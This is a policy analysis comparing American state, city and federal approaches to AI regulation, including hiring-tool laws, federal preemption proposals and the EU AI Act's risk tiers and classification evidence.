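In late 2024, Texas considered a broad law much like Colorado's and rejected it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, instead forbids a short list of purposes. No one may develop or deploy an AI system with intent to incite self-harm, violence or crime, to unlawfully discriminate against a protected group, or to infringe constitutional rights. An unequal effect on different groups does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. The act also bars state agencies from scoring citizens on their behaviour.

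The difference matters most when nobody meant any harm. For example, a hiring tool might select 40 of every 100 men who apply and 20 of every 100 women without the employer expecting it.

| Law | What it requires of the employer because of the gap |
|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 law (never in force) | Reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Nothing about the gap itself; an explanation to each rejected applicant |
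| New York City | A published audit summary with an impact ratio of 0.5 (women's selection rate divided by men's) |
| Texas | Nothing, because the employer did not intend it |

In all three places, federal law still prohibits employers from discriminating, and applicants can sue over a practice that has an unjustified unequal effect. The states differ on whether an employer has to check for discrimination and whom it has to tell.

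Texas's approach is easy to comply with because an honest employer has to do very little. It is also hard to enforce, because the attorney general has to prove what a company intended and must first give it 60 days to fix a curable violation. Although Texas has resisted federal uniformity in many fields, the act overrides local AI rules, so Houston could not adopt an audit requirement like New York City's.

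No one has measured whether Texas's approach attracts AI companies or leaves job applicants worse off than Colorado's would have. The Texas law is eleven months old, and Colorado's first law, the natural comparison, never applied to anyone. Comparing investment in the two states would also pick up differences in electricity prices, land and taxes, which probably matter more to a company building data centres than a rule on discriminatory intent does.

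### New York City's audits, mostly unseen

New York City has the longest record with a working law on AI in hiring, though the evidence from it mainly concerns enforcement. The law is narrow, covering a score only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A software score that counts for 30 percent of an applicant's ranking, with experience at 40 percent and a skills test at 30 percent, falls outside the law. The same score would very probably be covered in Colorado, because it is more than a trivial factor and affects who gets the job.

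The employer also decides for itself whether its tool is covered. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers chose the phrase "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

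The New York State Comptroller's auditors reported in December 2025 that they had found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city's consumer protection department had found one apparent violation. The department relied mostly on complaints, and it had received only two in two years. The city's hotline sent three quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law to the wrong place.

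Complaints are a poor basis for enforcing this kind of law. A candidate who doesn't receive the required notice is unlikely to know the employer used the software, so she has no reason to complain. The penalties are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though they can accumulate daily. Colorado may have the same problem, because its attorney general will depend on rejected applicants who may never have received the explanation they are entitled to.

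Agarwal and colleagues found that two sets of bank examiners could apply the same standards quite differently. New York City's case is more extreme. The auditors and the department reviewed the same companies under the same law, but the auditors found 17 possible violations and the department found one. On paper, the city's law is one of the more demanding in the country, but an employer that had watched the city enforce it might reasonably have ignored it. Until enforcement improves, counting legal duties will overstate how differently companies behave from place to place.

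Even if every employer complied, the published summaries would not show whether audits make hiring fairer. They give selection rates for people who went through the software, but not how the same employers chose among applicants before they bought it or how similar employers choose without it. Researchers would need hiring records from audited and unaudited employers over several years, and the city's law doesn't require anyone to keep or share them for that purpose.

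## Federal override of state rules: past cases and current proposals

Congress can override most of these state and city laws, and it has done so for many other technologies. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, reviewed a century of such decisions for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They found that Congress usually stepped in because conflicting state laws were splitting up a national industry, one state was in effect setting the rule for everyone, or the subject needed expertise that few states could afford.

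### Aircraft, cars and food labels

In the 1950s, military and civilian aircraft in the United States flew under separate rules, and some of the planes collided. Congress responded in 1958 by creating the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration and giving it sole control of the airspace. Twenty years later, Congress removed most federal control of airline fares and routes and forbade states to regulate an airline's "rates, routes, or services". Without that ban, states could have reimposed the controls Congress had abolished.

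The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is the closest precedent for overriding state AI laws without replacing them, but it is only a partial one because federal safety rules for aircraft stayed in force. Congress also relied on competition between airlines to keep fares down. Competition between AI companies does much less to protect people who aren't their customers, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software.

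California set the first American limits on car emissions in the early 1960s because of the smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed them, then argued that California was a special case that other states didn't need to copy. When New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider limits, the carmakers asked for a national standard. Congress authorised one in 1965 and overrode state rules in 1967, but it allowed California, which already had rules, to apply for waivers. California can lose those waivers if it lacks support in Washington. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked three of them, and California sued.

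Food manufacturers also asked for federal rules once many states were considering nutrition-labelling bills in the late 1980s. State officials feared that a federal rule would be weak and that Washington would enforce it poorly. Congress met both objections in 1990 by writing strict requirements that states could enforce but not change.

Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food is the clearest case of Congress reacting to a single state. The law took effect in July 2016, and within a month President Obama signed a federal law that barred state labels and replaced them with a far weaker national requirement. No other state had such a law in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough other states joined them. About half the states were considering bills or ballot measures. Experts broadly agreed that the food carried no extra risk,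 so many people thought prominent labels would mislead shoppers. Fu and Phillips-Robins argued that overriding a lone state makes sense only if its rule is out of line with the others, badly designed and likely to become the national standard in practice.

In all four cases Congress put some federal rule in place, and the major overrides usually had support from both parties. These overrides tended to come after state rules had begun to multiply but before those rules were well established. By then the industry feared many state rules more than a single federal rule, which gave it a reason to accept regulation. If Congress had overridden the states at the start, carmakers and food companies would have had much less reason to bargain.

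These examples are better evidence about politics than about good policy, because Congress acted in all of them. We can't learn from them how often Congress left differing state rules alone, or whether the country did better in those cases. A single national regulator can also be too strict. Fu and Phillips-Robins noted that critics say the federal agencies regulating nuclear power and medicines have slowed innovation well beyond what safety requires.

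In September 2025 they judged that the feared chaos of conflicting AI laws had not arrived. Since then California, New York and Illinois have all adopted laws on frontier models, which brings regulation of the models themselves closer to the point at which Congress has usually acted. But those laws mostly agree, and Colorado, the one plausible outlier, has replaced its law with a milder one.

### What the Constitution forbids when Congress is silent

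The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long read it as an implied limit on state laws that obstruct that trade, even where Congress hasn't passed a law. Courts almost always strike down state laws that openly favour local businesses over outsiders. They may also strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, a test the Supreme Court set out in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

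*Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981) is a rare case in which the Supreme Court struck down a state safety rule. Iowa banned most 65-foot double-trailer trucks, although every other state in the West and Midwest allowed them. Trucking companies crossing the country had to use smaller trucks, uncouple the trailers at the border, or drive around Iowa, which cost the industry about $12.6 million a year. The evidence showed that the longer trucks were as safe as those Iowa allowed, and that the detours moved accidents to other states. Iowa also made exceptions that helped its own border cities and truck manufacturers.

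The Court was much more tolerant in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in cages too small to turn around in. California imports almost all of its pork, so nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. Producers argued that a pig's meat goes to many states after slaughter, so farmers would have to meet California's rule for animals sold mostly elsewhere, at an extra cost of about 9 percent. This is nearly the same as the argument that an AI developer can't train one model for California and another for Nevada.

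Five justices rejected the challenge. The producers had conceded that the law treated Californian and outside farmers alike, and the Court refused to strike down state laws almost automatically because they affect business in other states. The justices disagreed about whether courts should weigh economic costs against moral benefits such as the welfare of pigs, but six kept some form of the balancing test. Four would have let the producers try to prove their case.

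After that decision, most of the AI laws described above look fairly safe from a Commerce Clause challenge. Colorado's duty to explain a rejection protects people in Colorado and applies equally to local and outside companies. California's frontier law covers any developer above its size thresholds, wherever it is based. A law would be at greater risk if it required a model design that other states forbade, had little evidence of benefit, and exempted the state's own companies, which would make it resemble Iowa's truck ban. The clause therefore gives companies some protection from extreme rules but almost none from having to comply with many reasonable ones.

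The result is different when Congress has barred states from adding their own rules. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down another California law on pigs, which included a ban on selling meat from animals that couldn't walk. Federal law already barred states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate, so the Court didn't consider whether California's rule was reasonable.

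### Why an executive order can't cancel a state law

The Constitution makes federal laws and treaties supreme over state law, but not the president's instructions. An executive order directs how federal officials use powers they already have. A federal agency can override state law through its own regulations, but only if Congress has given it that authority. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, made this case against both the White House and the agencies in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

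President Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Executive Order 14365, issued on 11 December, directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. The order also told agencies to look for ways to withhold some broadband money and other grants from those states, and asked two regulators to consider whether their existing powers could override state rules.

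The president cannot complete any of these routes alone. A lawsuit needs a judge to agree, a grant condition needs a basis in the law that created the grant, and a regulation needs authority from Congress. The order reflected these limits by asking the president's advisers to draft legislation. The White House published a template for that legislation in March 2026, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

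The order can still influence states without cancelling their laws. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes direct political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. The Justice Department's involvement in the lawsuit over Colorado's first AI law probably added to the pressure on that state.

### From a ten-year ban to the FRONTIER Act

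The first serious attempt in Congress to override state AI laws, and the broadest, was a budget bill that the House of Representatives passed by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. It would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban covered any law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. It exempted laws with criminal penalties and laws that made AI easier to deploy. The bill would have imposed no new federal duties on companies in return.

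Republicans had put the ban in a budget bill because such bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, while most others need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. But a Senate rule lets opponents strike provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. To get around this rule, the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the ban as a condition of federal broadband funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. A state could have kept its AI laws by giving up the money. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter, five-year version, then withdrew her support, partly out of concern for children's safety. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

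A ban of this kind might also have run into legal trouble. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress can't simply order states not to legislate, because an override must work as a rule for private parties. Fu and Phillips-Robins took this to mean that Congress must regulate the companies concerned, but the law is less settled than that. The Court accepted the 1978 airline law because it gave airlines a right to set their fares free of state control, and Congress could try to give AI companies a similar right.

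The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and hire a federally licensed auditor every six months. The draft would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, and made it the regulator.

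This federal regime would have been stronger than the state laws in some respects. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory framework, which the state has no realistic way to improve. Federal officials could have set a minimum quality for such documents. Illinois will let developers pay the auditors who check them and won't require those auditors to be licensed, so auditors could compete to be lenient. However, the draft was weaker on how quickly developers must report incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft adopted California's deadline for reporting most serious incidents rather than the shorter one set by New York and Illinois.

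Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Its sponsors then wrote a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July with two more members of each party, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits or incident reporting, instead of overriding laws on "development". According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and expressly preserves laws on the use of AI, laws protecting minors and laws that apply to everyone.

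The FRONTIER Act would replace the state laws with federal requirements. Large developers would need safety frameworks and annual compliance audits, and the very largest would also need continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development or use for up to 45 days on a provisional finding and 90 days on a full one. State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the transparency and audit duties, much as states enforce nutrition labels. The sponsors' summary gives no end date for the override. Americans for Responsible Innovation considered the bill an improvement on the June draft but still objected to the override and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

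Trahan has since revised the bill, and it is now one of the three that Hashim, Irwin and Ford found would leave stronger state laws in place. They noted that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Of the other two, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

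Other proposals still include an override. One is the September Senate draft that Stan described, although the negotiators had not settled its terms. In October, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web) reported that a bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Blackburn has a rival federal framework with strict protections for children.

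| Proposal | State laws it overrides | What replaces them | When the override ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Most laws regulating AI | Nothing | After ten years, later cut to five |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | None directly | Nothing | No override to end |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors | After three years |
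| FRONTIER Act as introduced (July 2026) | Developer duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Federal duties on the same subjects, plus emergency orders | No end date in the sponsors' summary |
| FRONTIER Act as revised (by December 2026) | No stronger state laws | A federal minimum alongside them | No override of stronger laws to end |

None of these bills has become law. The override has narrowed with each version of the Obernolte and Trahan bill, which fits Jung's argument that preemption will take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved. Democrats had little reason to accept a broad override once their states had passed laws that it would displace.

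### National rules for building, state rules for using

The June draft divided federal from state power at the point where a company finishes building a model and releases it. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought this was a natural place to start. Developing a large model costs a great deal up front, while serving one more customer costs little, and the developer can build many products on the same model. These are features of a national market. A state government would also struggle to assemble the scientists and classified knowledge needed to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Local officials, however, already know their own housing and insurance markets.

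The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that a state may govern how people use AI within its borders, but that if it dictates how companies train models, it is legislating for people in other states who never voted for its lawmakers. This objection has force, but after the Supreme Court's pork decision, courts are unlikely to enforce it by themselves, so it is an argument for Congress to act on.

The line between regulating use and regulating development is hard to draw because companies can comply with many rules about use only by changing the model. Suppose a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm when talking to children, and the law mentions only companies that offer chatbots to the public. If a company can comply by adding a filter that screens messages before children see them, the rule affects the finished product. If the filter misses too much and the company has to retrain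 the model, the same rule affects development. The line would then depend on how good filters are, which can change from year to year.

Courts would have to decide such cases from the wording of the override. Bullock compares the June draft's phrase, "specifically regulating," with the wording of older federal laws. A federal law on spam email overrides state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a court mostly looks at what the text of the state law covers. Other federal laws override anything "relating to" a subject, which reaches much further. Bullock expects courts to place "specifically regulating" between the two and to ask what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did with California's slaughterhouse rule. The Court reasoned that if a ban on sales could escape the override, a state could regulate slaughterhouses however it liked by banning the sale of meat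 produced in ways it disapproved of.

The draft also defined development broadly, to include choosing training objectives, adjusting a model's weights, and testing before release whether the model was safe enough to deploy. On Bullock's reading, the override would almost certainly have covered parts of Texas's act, California's training-data law and Colorado's new hiring law, none of which is mainly about catastrophic risk. The table compares the June draft with the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The entries for the June draft follow Bullock, except for New York City's audit, and the remaining entries are inferred from the sponsors' summary.

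| State or local rule | June draft: laws on development | July bill: listed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| California's safety frameworks for frontier models | Overridden | Overridden |
| California's training-data summaries | Almost certainly overridden | Probably kept |
| Colorado's hiring law | Almost certainly overridden, at least for developers | Probably kept |
| Chatbot rules for children | Uncertain | Kept |
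| New York City's bias audit | Probably kept, since employers must arrange it | Kept |

Listing subjects is more predictable, because a judge can ask what a law is about without first working out how a company would comply. It also ties the override to what the federal law provides. Bullock had proposed nearly the same exchange in July, with federal rules on catastrophic risk replacing state rules on the same subject. He thought it would win over many opponents of the June draft.

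A list can still leave a gap if federal and state rules cover different companies. California and New York apply their main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The July bill counted a developer as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A software company with $600 million in revenue that had trained one frontier model and spent $900 million on AI would have needed a safety framework under the state laws but not under the bill, and the bill would have stopped the states from requiring one. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending would have been exempt from the states' main duties but subject to the federal ones.

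Bullock worries more about the state laws that an override would block in the future. AI models are improving quickly, and he expects states to pass laws between 2027 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. States have found it far easier than Congress to legislate on AI, so an override could leave the country with the rules of 2026 long after they had become inadequate. An expiry date reduces this risk, but three years is a long time at the current rate of progress, and Congress could renew the override without strengthening any rules.

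This objection is much stronger against a federal ceiling on model rules than against a federal floor. A floor would provide federal expertise while leaving California or Illinois free to respond to a new danger, though the strictest large state could still set the rule for everyone. That drawback seems acceptable where a bad model can hurt people in every state, at least until states begin to demand incompatible tests of the same model.

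Keeping the current system also has drawbacks. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing system, improvised under powers that Congress had not designed for AI and without due process for the company. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have made its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would have had to justify each order at a hearing. Without such a law, the United States already has a national rule for the most powerful models in some circumstances, but officials decide its content case by case.

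## The EU's risk tiers: sorting AI systems by use

While Congress argues about how much state law to override, the EU has had a single law, the AI Act, for its 27 countries since 2024. The Act sets a few levels of strictness in advance, called risk tiers, and every product must be assigned to one. This can go wrong if too many products are assigned to the wrong tier.

The earlier example of four uses with ideal rules at 1, 2, 5 and 6 shows how putting uses in the wrong tier can cancel the benefit of having tiers. Two tiers, at 1.5 and 5.5, cut the loss from 17 under a single rule to 1. If the use whose ideal is 5 is mistakenly placed in the lenient tier, the loss rises to 13, which is still better than the single rule. If the use whose ideal is 2 is also placed in the strict tier, the loss rises to 25, which is worse than the single rule.

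### What each tier requires

The Act bans a short list of practices, including manipulating people in ways that seriously harm them, scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and inferring employees' emotions at work (except for medical or safety reasons). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added bans on systems that make realistic nude images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

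The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into the high-risk tier. The first covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The AI counts as high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. The second is Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections.

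The vendor of a high-risk system must manage risks, document the system, provide for human oversight and check the quality of its data. For nearly all Annex III uses, the vendor certifies its own compliance, and only some biometric systems need an outside assessor. A hiring tool therefore reaches the market without an independent check, whereas New York City requires a yearly outside audit of such tools. The employer that uses the tool has fewer duties, which include assigning a competent person to oversee it and telling applicants about it.

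Separate disclosure rules require chatbots to make clear that they are machines, and generated images, audio, video and text to carry machine-readable marks. Some systems, such as a chatbot that interviews job applicants, can fall under both these rules and the high-risk ones. For all other systems, such as spam filters and film recommenders, companies have to do little under the Act beyond helping their staff understand the AI they use.

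### Duties that follow the model

The Act also regulates general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. As European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains, these rules depend on what a model can do rather than how people use it. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models for regulators and companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data.

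The most capable models face further duties because they could cause what the Act calls systemic risk. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. Whether customers use these models for poetry or hiring, developers must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

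The EU therefore regulates uses of AI by context and AI models nearly uniformly, and both sets of rules apply in every member state. The June draft in Congress proposed a similar split between federal and state law, but the EU wrote both sets of rules itself.

### One language model, two jobs

Suppose a vendor builds two products on the same language model, one that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and one that schedules interviews by email with applicants a recruiter has already chosen. The classification test gives the two products different results.

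| Question | Ranking applicants | Scheduling interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Act ban it? | No | No |
| Is it part of a product with EU safety rules? | No | No |
| Is it an Annex III use? | Yes, it evaluates candidates | Probably, since recruitment is on the list |
| Does the exception in Article 6(3) apply? | No | Probably, as a narrow procedural task |
| Result | High-risk | Not high-risk, but the vendor must document why and register the system |

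Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. The exemption has four grounds. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as filing CVs by the job applied for. It may improve work a person has finished, such as the wording of a recruiter's letter. It may point out departures from an employer's usual pattern of decisions so that a person can check them. Or it may do preparatory work, such as translating CVs.

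The exception never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they would do a job. Ranking applicants almost certainly counts as profiling, so the vendor couldn't avoid the high-risk tier by calling its ranking "preparatory". Colorado's law also guards against such relabelling.

The scheduler could lose its exemption through a small change, even with the same underlying model. It would be profiling applicants if it offered the best interview slots to those it rated most promising. If it dropped anyone who failed to reply within a day, it would be influencing who got the job without rating anybody.

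Vendors apply this test to their own products, and no official has to approve the result. The Commission wanted to stop requiring vendors that use the exception to register their systems in the EU's public database, but the Parliament and the member states refused, according to the law firm Cooley. They simplified the form instead. Registration is the main way outsiders can learn that a company has used the exception. New York City has no such register for hiring tools that fall outside its audit law.

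### How often people can sort real systems

appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, tried to sort 106 real AI systems by risk tier in *AI Act* (2023). The systems came from a public library and spanned ten business functions. appliedAI classed 18 percent as high-risk, 42 percent as low-risk and 40 percent as unclear. One system was possibly banned. If all the unclear systems turned out to be high-risk, that tier would contain 58 percent of the sample.

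| Business function | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Customer service | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Marketing and sales | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| All ten functions | 19 | 42 | 44 |

Nearly all the human resources systems fell into one tier and nearly all the marketing systems into the opposite one, which is the kind of clustering a tier system needs. Most of the unclear cases came from a few ambiguous phrases in the rules. For instance, appliedAI couldn't tell whether software that recommends a task to a worker "allocates" it, or whether a program that predicts when a machine will need repair is a safety component of that machine.

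The 40 percent figure is a poor guide to the law today. appliedAI worked from drafts of the law that predated Article 6(3) and from short public descriptions of each system. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the sample also leaned towards German industry.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a newer and much larger study by the same institute, appliedAI Institute for Europe, applies the final law to 2,451 uses of products from 628 German AI start-ups. Five language models classified each use by majority vote, based on a description that another model had gathered from the web, and two people then reviewed the result. The reviewers could not place 69 start-ups, or 11 percent. Of the other 559, 25.4 percent were high-risk, 26.3 percent had only disclosure duties and 48.3 percent were low-risk.

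The institute contrasts its 25.4 percent with the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk, and concludes that the estimate doesn't apply to German start-ups. But the institute counted start-ups rather than applications. It put each start-up in the highest tier that any of its products reached, and the average start-up had about four uses. If each use had an independent 7 percent chance of being high-risk, about a quarter of start-ups with four uses would have at least one high-risk use. Uses within one company tend to be alike, so the true share of high-risk uses is probably above 7 percent, but it could easily be within the Commission's range.

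Two other features of the study push the high-risk share up. The reviewers did not apply the Article 6(3) exception, because no official guidance on it existed yet. The language models were also stricter than the reviewers. In 55 of their 58 disagreements, the models put a start-up in the high-risk tier when the reviewers thought it belonged lower. The models never missed a start-up that the reviewers considered high-risk, but this is weaker evidence of their accuracy because the reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own.

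The fall from 40 to 11 percent doesn't prove that the final law is clearer, because the two samples differ and the reviewers in the newer study settled disagreements by choosing the "most reasonable" class. In many of the cases they left open, the missing information was about the product rather than the law. For example, a platform that predicts battery failures might be high-risk in a power grid and low-risk in a warehouse, and its website doesn't show where customers use it. Shift-planning software may be low-risk if it bases shifts on expected customer numbers and high-risk if it bases them on the traits of individual employees.

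Vendors can have trouble classifying AI systems under the Act, even though they know their own products. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff a web tool that asks the Act's classification questions in order. Eleven classified a system of theirs while researchers watched, and 67 worked alone. Of those who worked alone, 21 reported trouble with particular questions. Nine named the question about regulated products, because answering it means knowing which of about twenty EU product laws applies and when that law requires an outside assessment. Among the eleven who were watched, half of those who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the tool without help.

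The study measured difficulty and confidence but not whether the answers were right, though some mistakes were apparent. Several people misclassified their system when working through the list of banned practices because they considered how someone might misuse the system rather than what they had designed it to do.

The most important test would be to give the same systems to several national authorities and compare their answers, much as the study of American bank examiners did, but nobody has run it yet. On the limited evidence so far, most products seem easy to place in a tier, and the hard ones are concentrated in product safety, infrastructure and borderline employment tools. Tiers are therefore probably better than a single rule for all uses, since misclassification would have to be very common to cancel their benefit.

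### Guidance that came late, and boundaries that move

The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on classification by 2 February 2026. It published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The draft covers only how to tell whether a system is high-risk, not how to comply if it is. It gives examples of systems that do and don't belong in the tier, the kind of help that people in Schnitzer and colleagues' study used most.

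The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that it will become a benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and it needs a real dispute to do so. The main high-risk duties are still a year away, so a ruling could take until the end of the decade.

The July amendment has already narrowed the high-risk tier in two ways. AI that only assists users, saves energy or improves convenience no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. The amendment also took industrial machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery by August 2028. The AI in a robot arm, for example, will still face safety rules, but inspectors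 who already know such machines will enforce them.

The Commission can also add uses to Annex III, or adjust the exceptions in Article 6(3), without a new law, unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months. This makes the tiers easier to correct than an ordinary statute, which partly answers the worry that mistakes in a continent-wide rule would persist. But a vendor whose product is near the boundary between two tiers can't be sure that it will stay in the same tier.

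### One text, 27 enforcers

The Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national legislation. It still leaves countries a number of choices.

| Subject | What each country decides |
|---|---|
| Penalties | Fines below EU-wide maximums, and when a warning is enough |
| Public bodies | Whether officials can fine them at all |
| Live facial recognition by police | Whether to allow it in the few situations that the Act permits |
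| Workers | Whether to protect them more strongly when employers use AI |
| Road tests of AI in vehicles | Whether to allow them outside supervised sandboxes, and on what terms |

The AI Act lets EU countries set stricter rules to protect workers. Germany, for example, could require an outside bias audit of employers' hiring tools if it framed the duty as worker protection, although a court might have to decide how far this freedom extends to job applicants. On most other subjects, countries can't add their own requirements to a product that already meets the Act's.

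EU countries have also moved at different speeds. They were supposed to name their enforcement authorities by August 2025, but *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, reports delays in many member states and unclear coordination with the EU. The July amendment cites these delays as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. No one can say yet what effect the delays have had, because those duties don't apply anywhere.

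In the five German states with the most AI start-ups, the appliedAI Institute for Europe found broadly similar shares of high-risk, disclosure-only and low-risk companies, but a different mix of industries in each state. If that holds across the EU, countries have little reason to set different rules but good reason to give their regulators different expertise. For example, an authority that oversees many medical companies needs people who understand medical devices.

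### What data protection law shows

The EU already relies on national regulators to enforce a common technology law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. A company active in several EU countries deals mainly with a lead regulator in the country of its main establishment, usually where it makes decisions about personal data. Ireland's regulator leads for Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, and Luxembourg's leads for Amazon.

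Many critics expected companies to settle wherever the regulator was weakest. Lead regulators have been slow and sometimes lenient. Ireland took from August 2020 to May 2023 to decide its inquiry into Meta's transfers of European data to the United States. Regulators in other countries can object to a lead regulator's draft decision, and if they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, decides. Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but after the board intervened in 2021, the fine was €225 million. In the Meta case, Ireland proposed no fine, and the board's decision led to one of €1.2 billion.

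This does not establish forum shopping, in which companies choose a location because of its regulator. Google and Facebook had their European headquarters in Dublin years before the lead-regulator system existed, and Ireland also offered low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce. Luxembourg, the other favoured location, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, then the largest penalty under the law.

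Google's case is the closest thing to a test of forum shopping. In January 2019, France fined Google €50 million. France could act alone because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about data, so the company had no lead regulator. That same month, Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, which gave it a single lead regulator. This is weak evidence of forum shopping, because any company would prefer one regulator, even a strict one, to more than two dozen. Stronger evidence would be companies moving their main establishment after a regulator became stricter, which the largest firms have generally not done. Enforcement has been slow and sometimes lenient, but the evidence supports at most a suspicion of forum shopping. The American bank study found stronger evidence, since banks' choices of state were related to how examiners behaved there.

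Companies gain less from choosing where to be based under the AI Act, because it has no lead regulator for most AI systems. An authority can act against any system on sale in its own country, wherever the vendor is based, and if another country objects, the Commission decides. A Dublin company selling hiring software in Munich would still face the German authority. The drawback is that 27 authorities may read Annex III differently, the problem that lead regulators were meant to solve. Some forum shopping is still possible, because a vendor that needs an outside assessment can generally pick an assessor in any member state.

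### Later deadlines and a stronger centre

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for hiring tools and other Annex III uses to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union explained that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. Vendors were supposed to have official standards they could follow to be presumed compliant. According to European Parliament Research, the bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had finished only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

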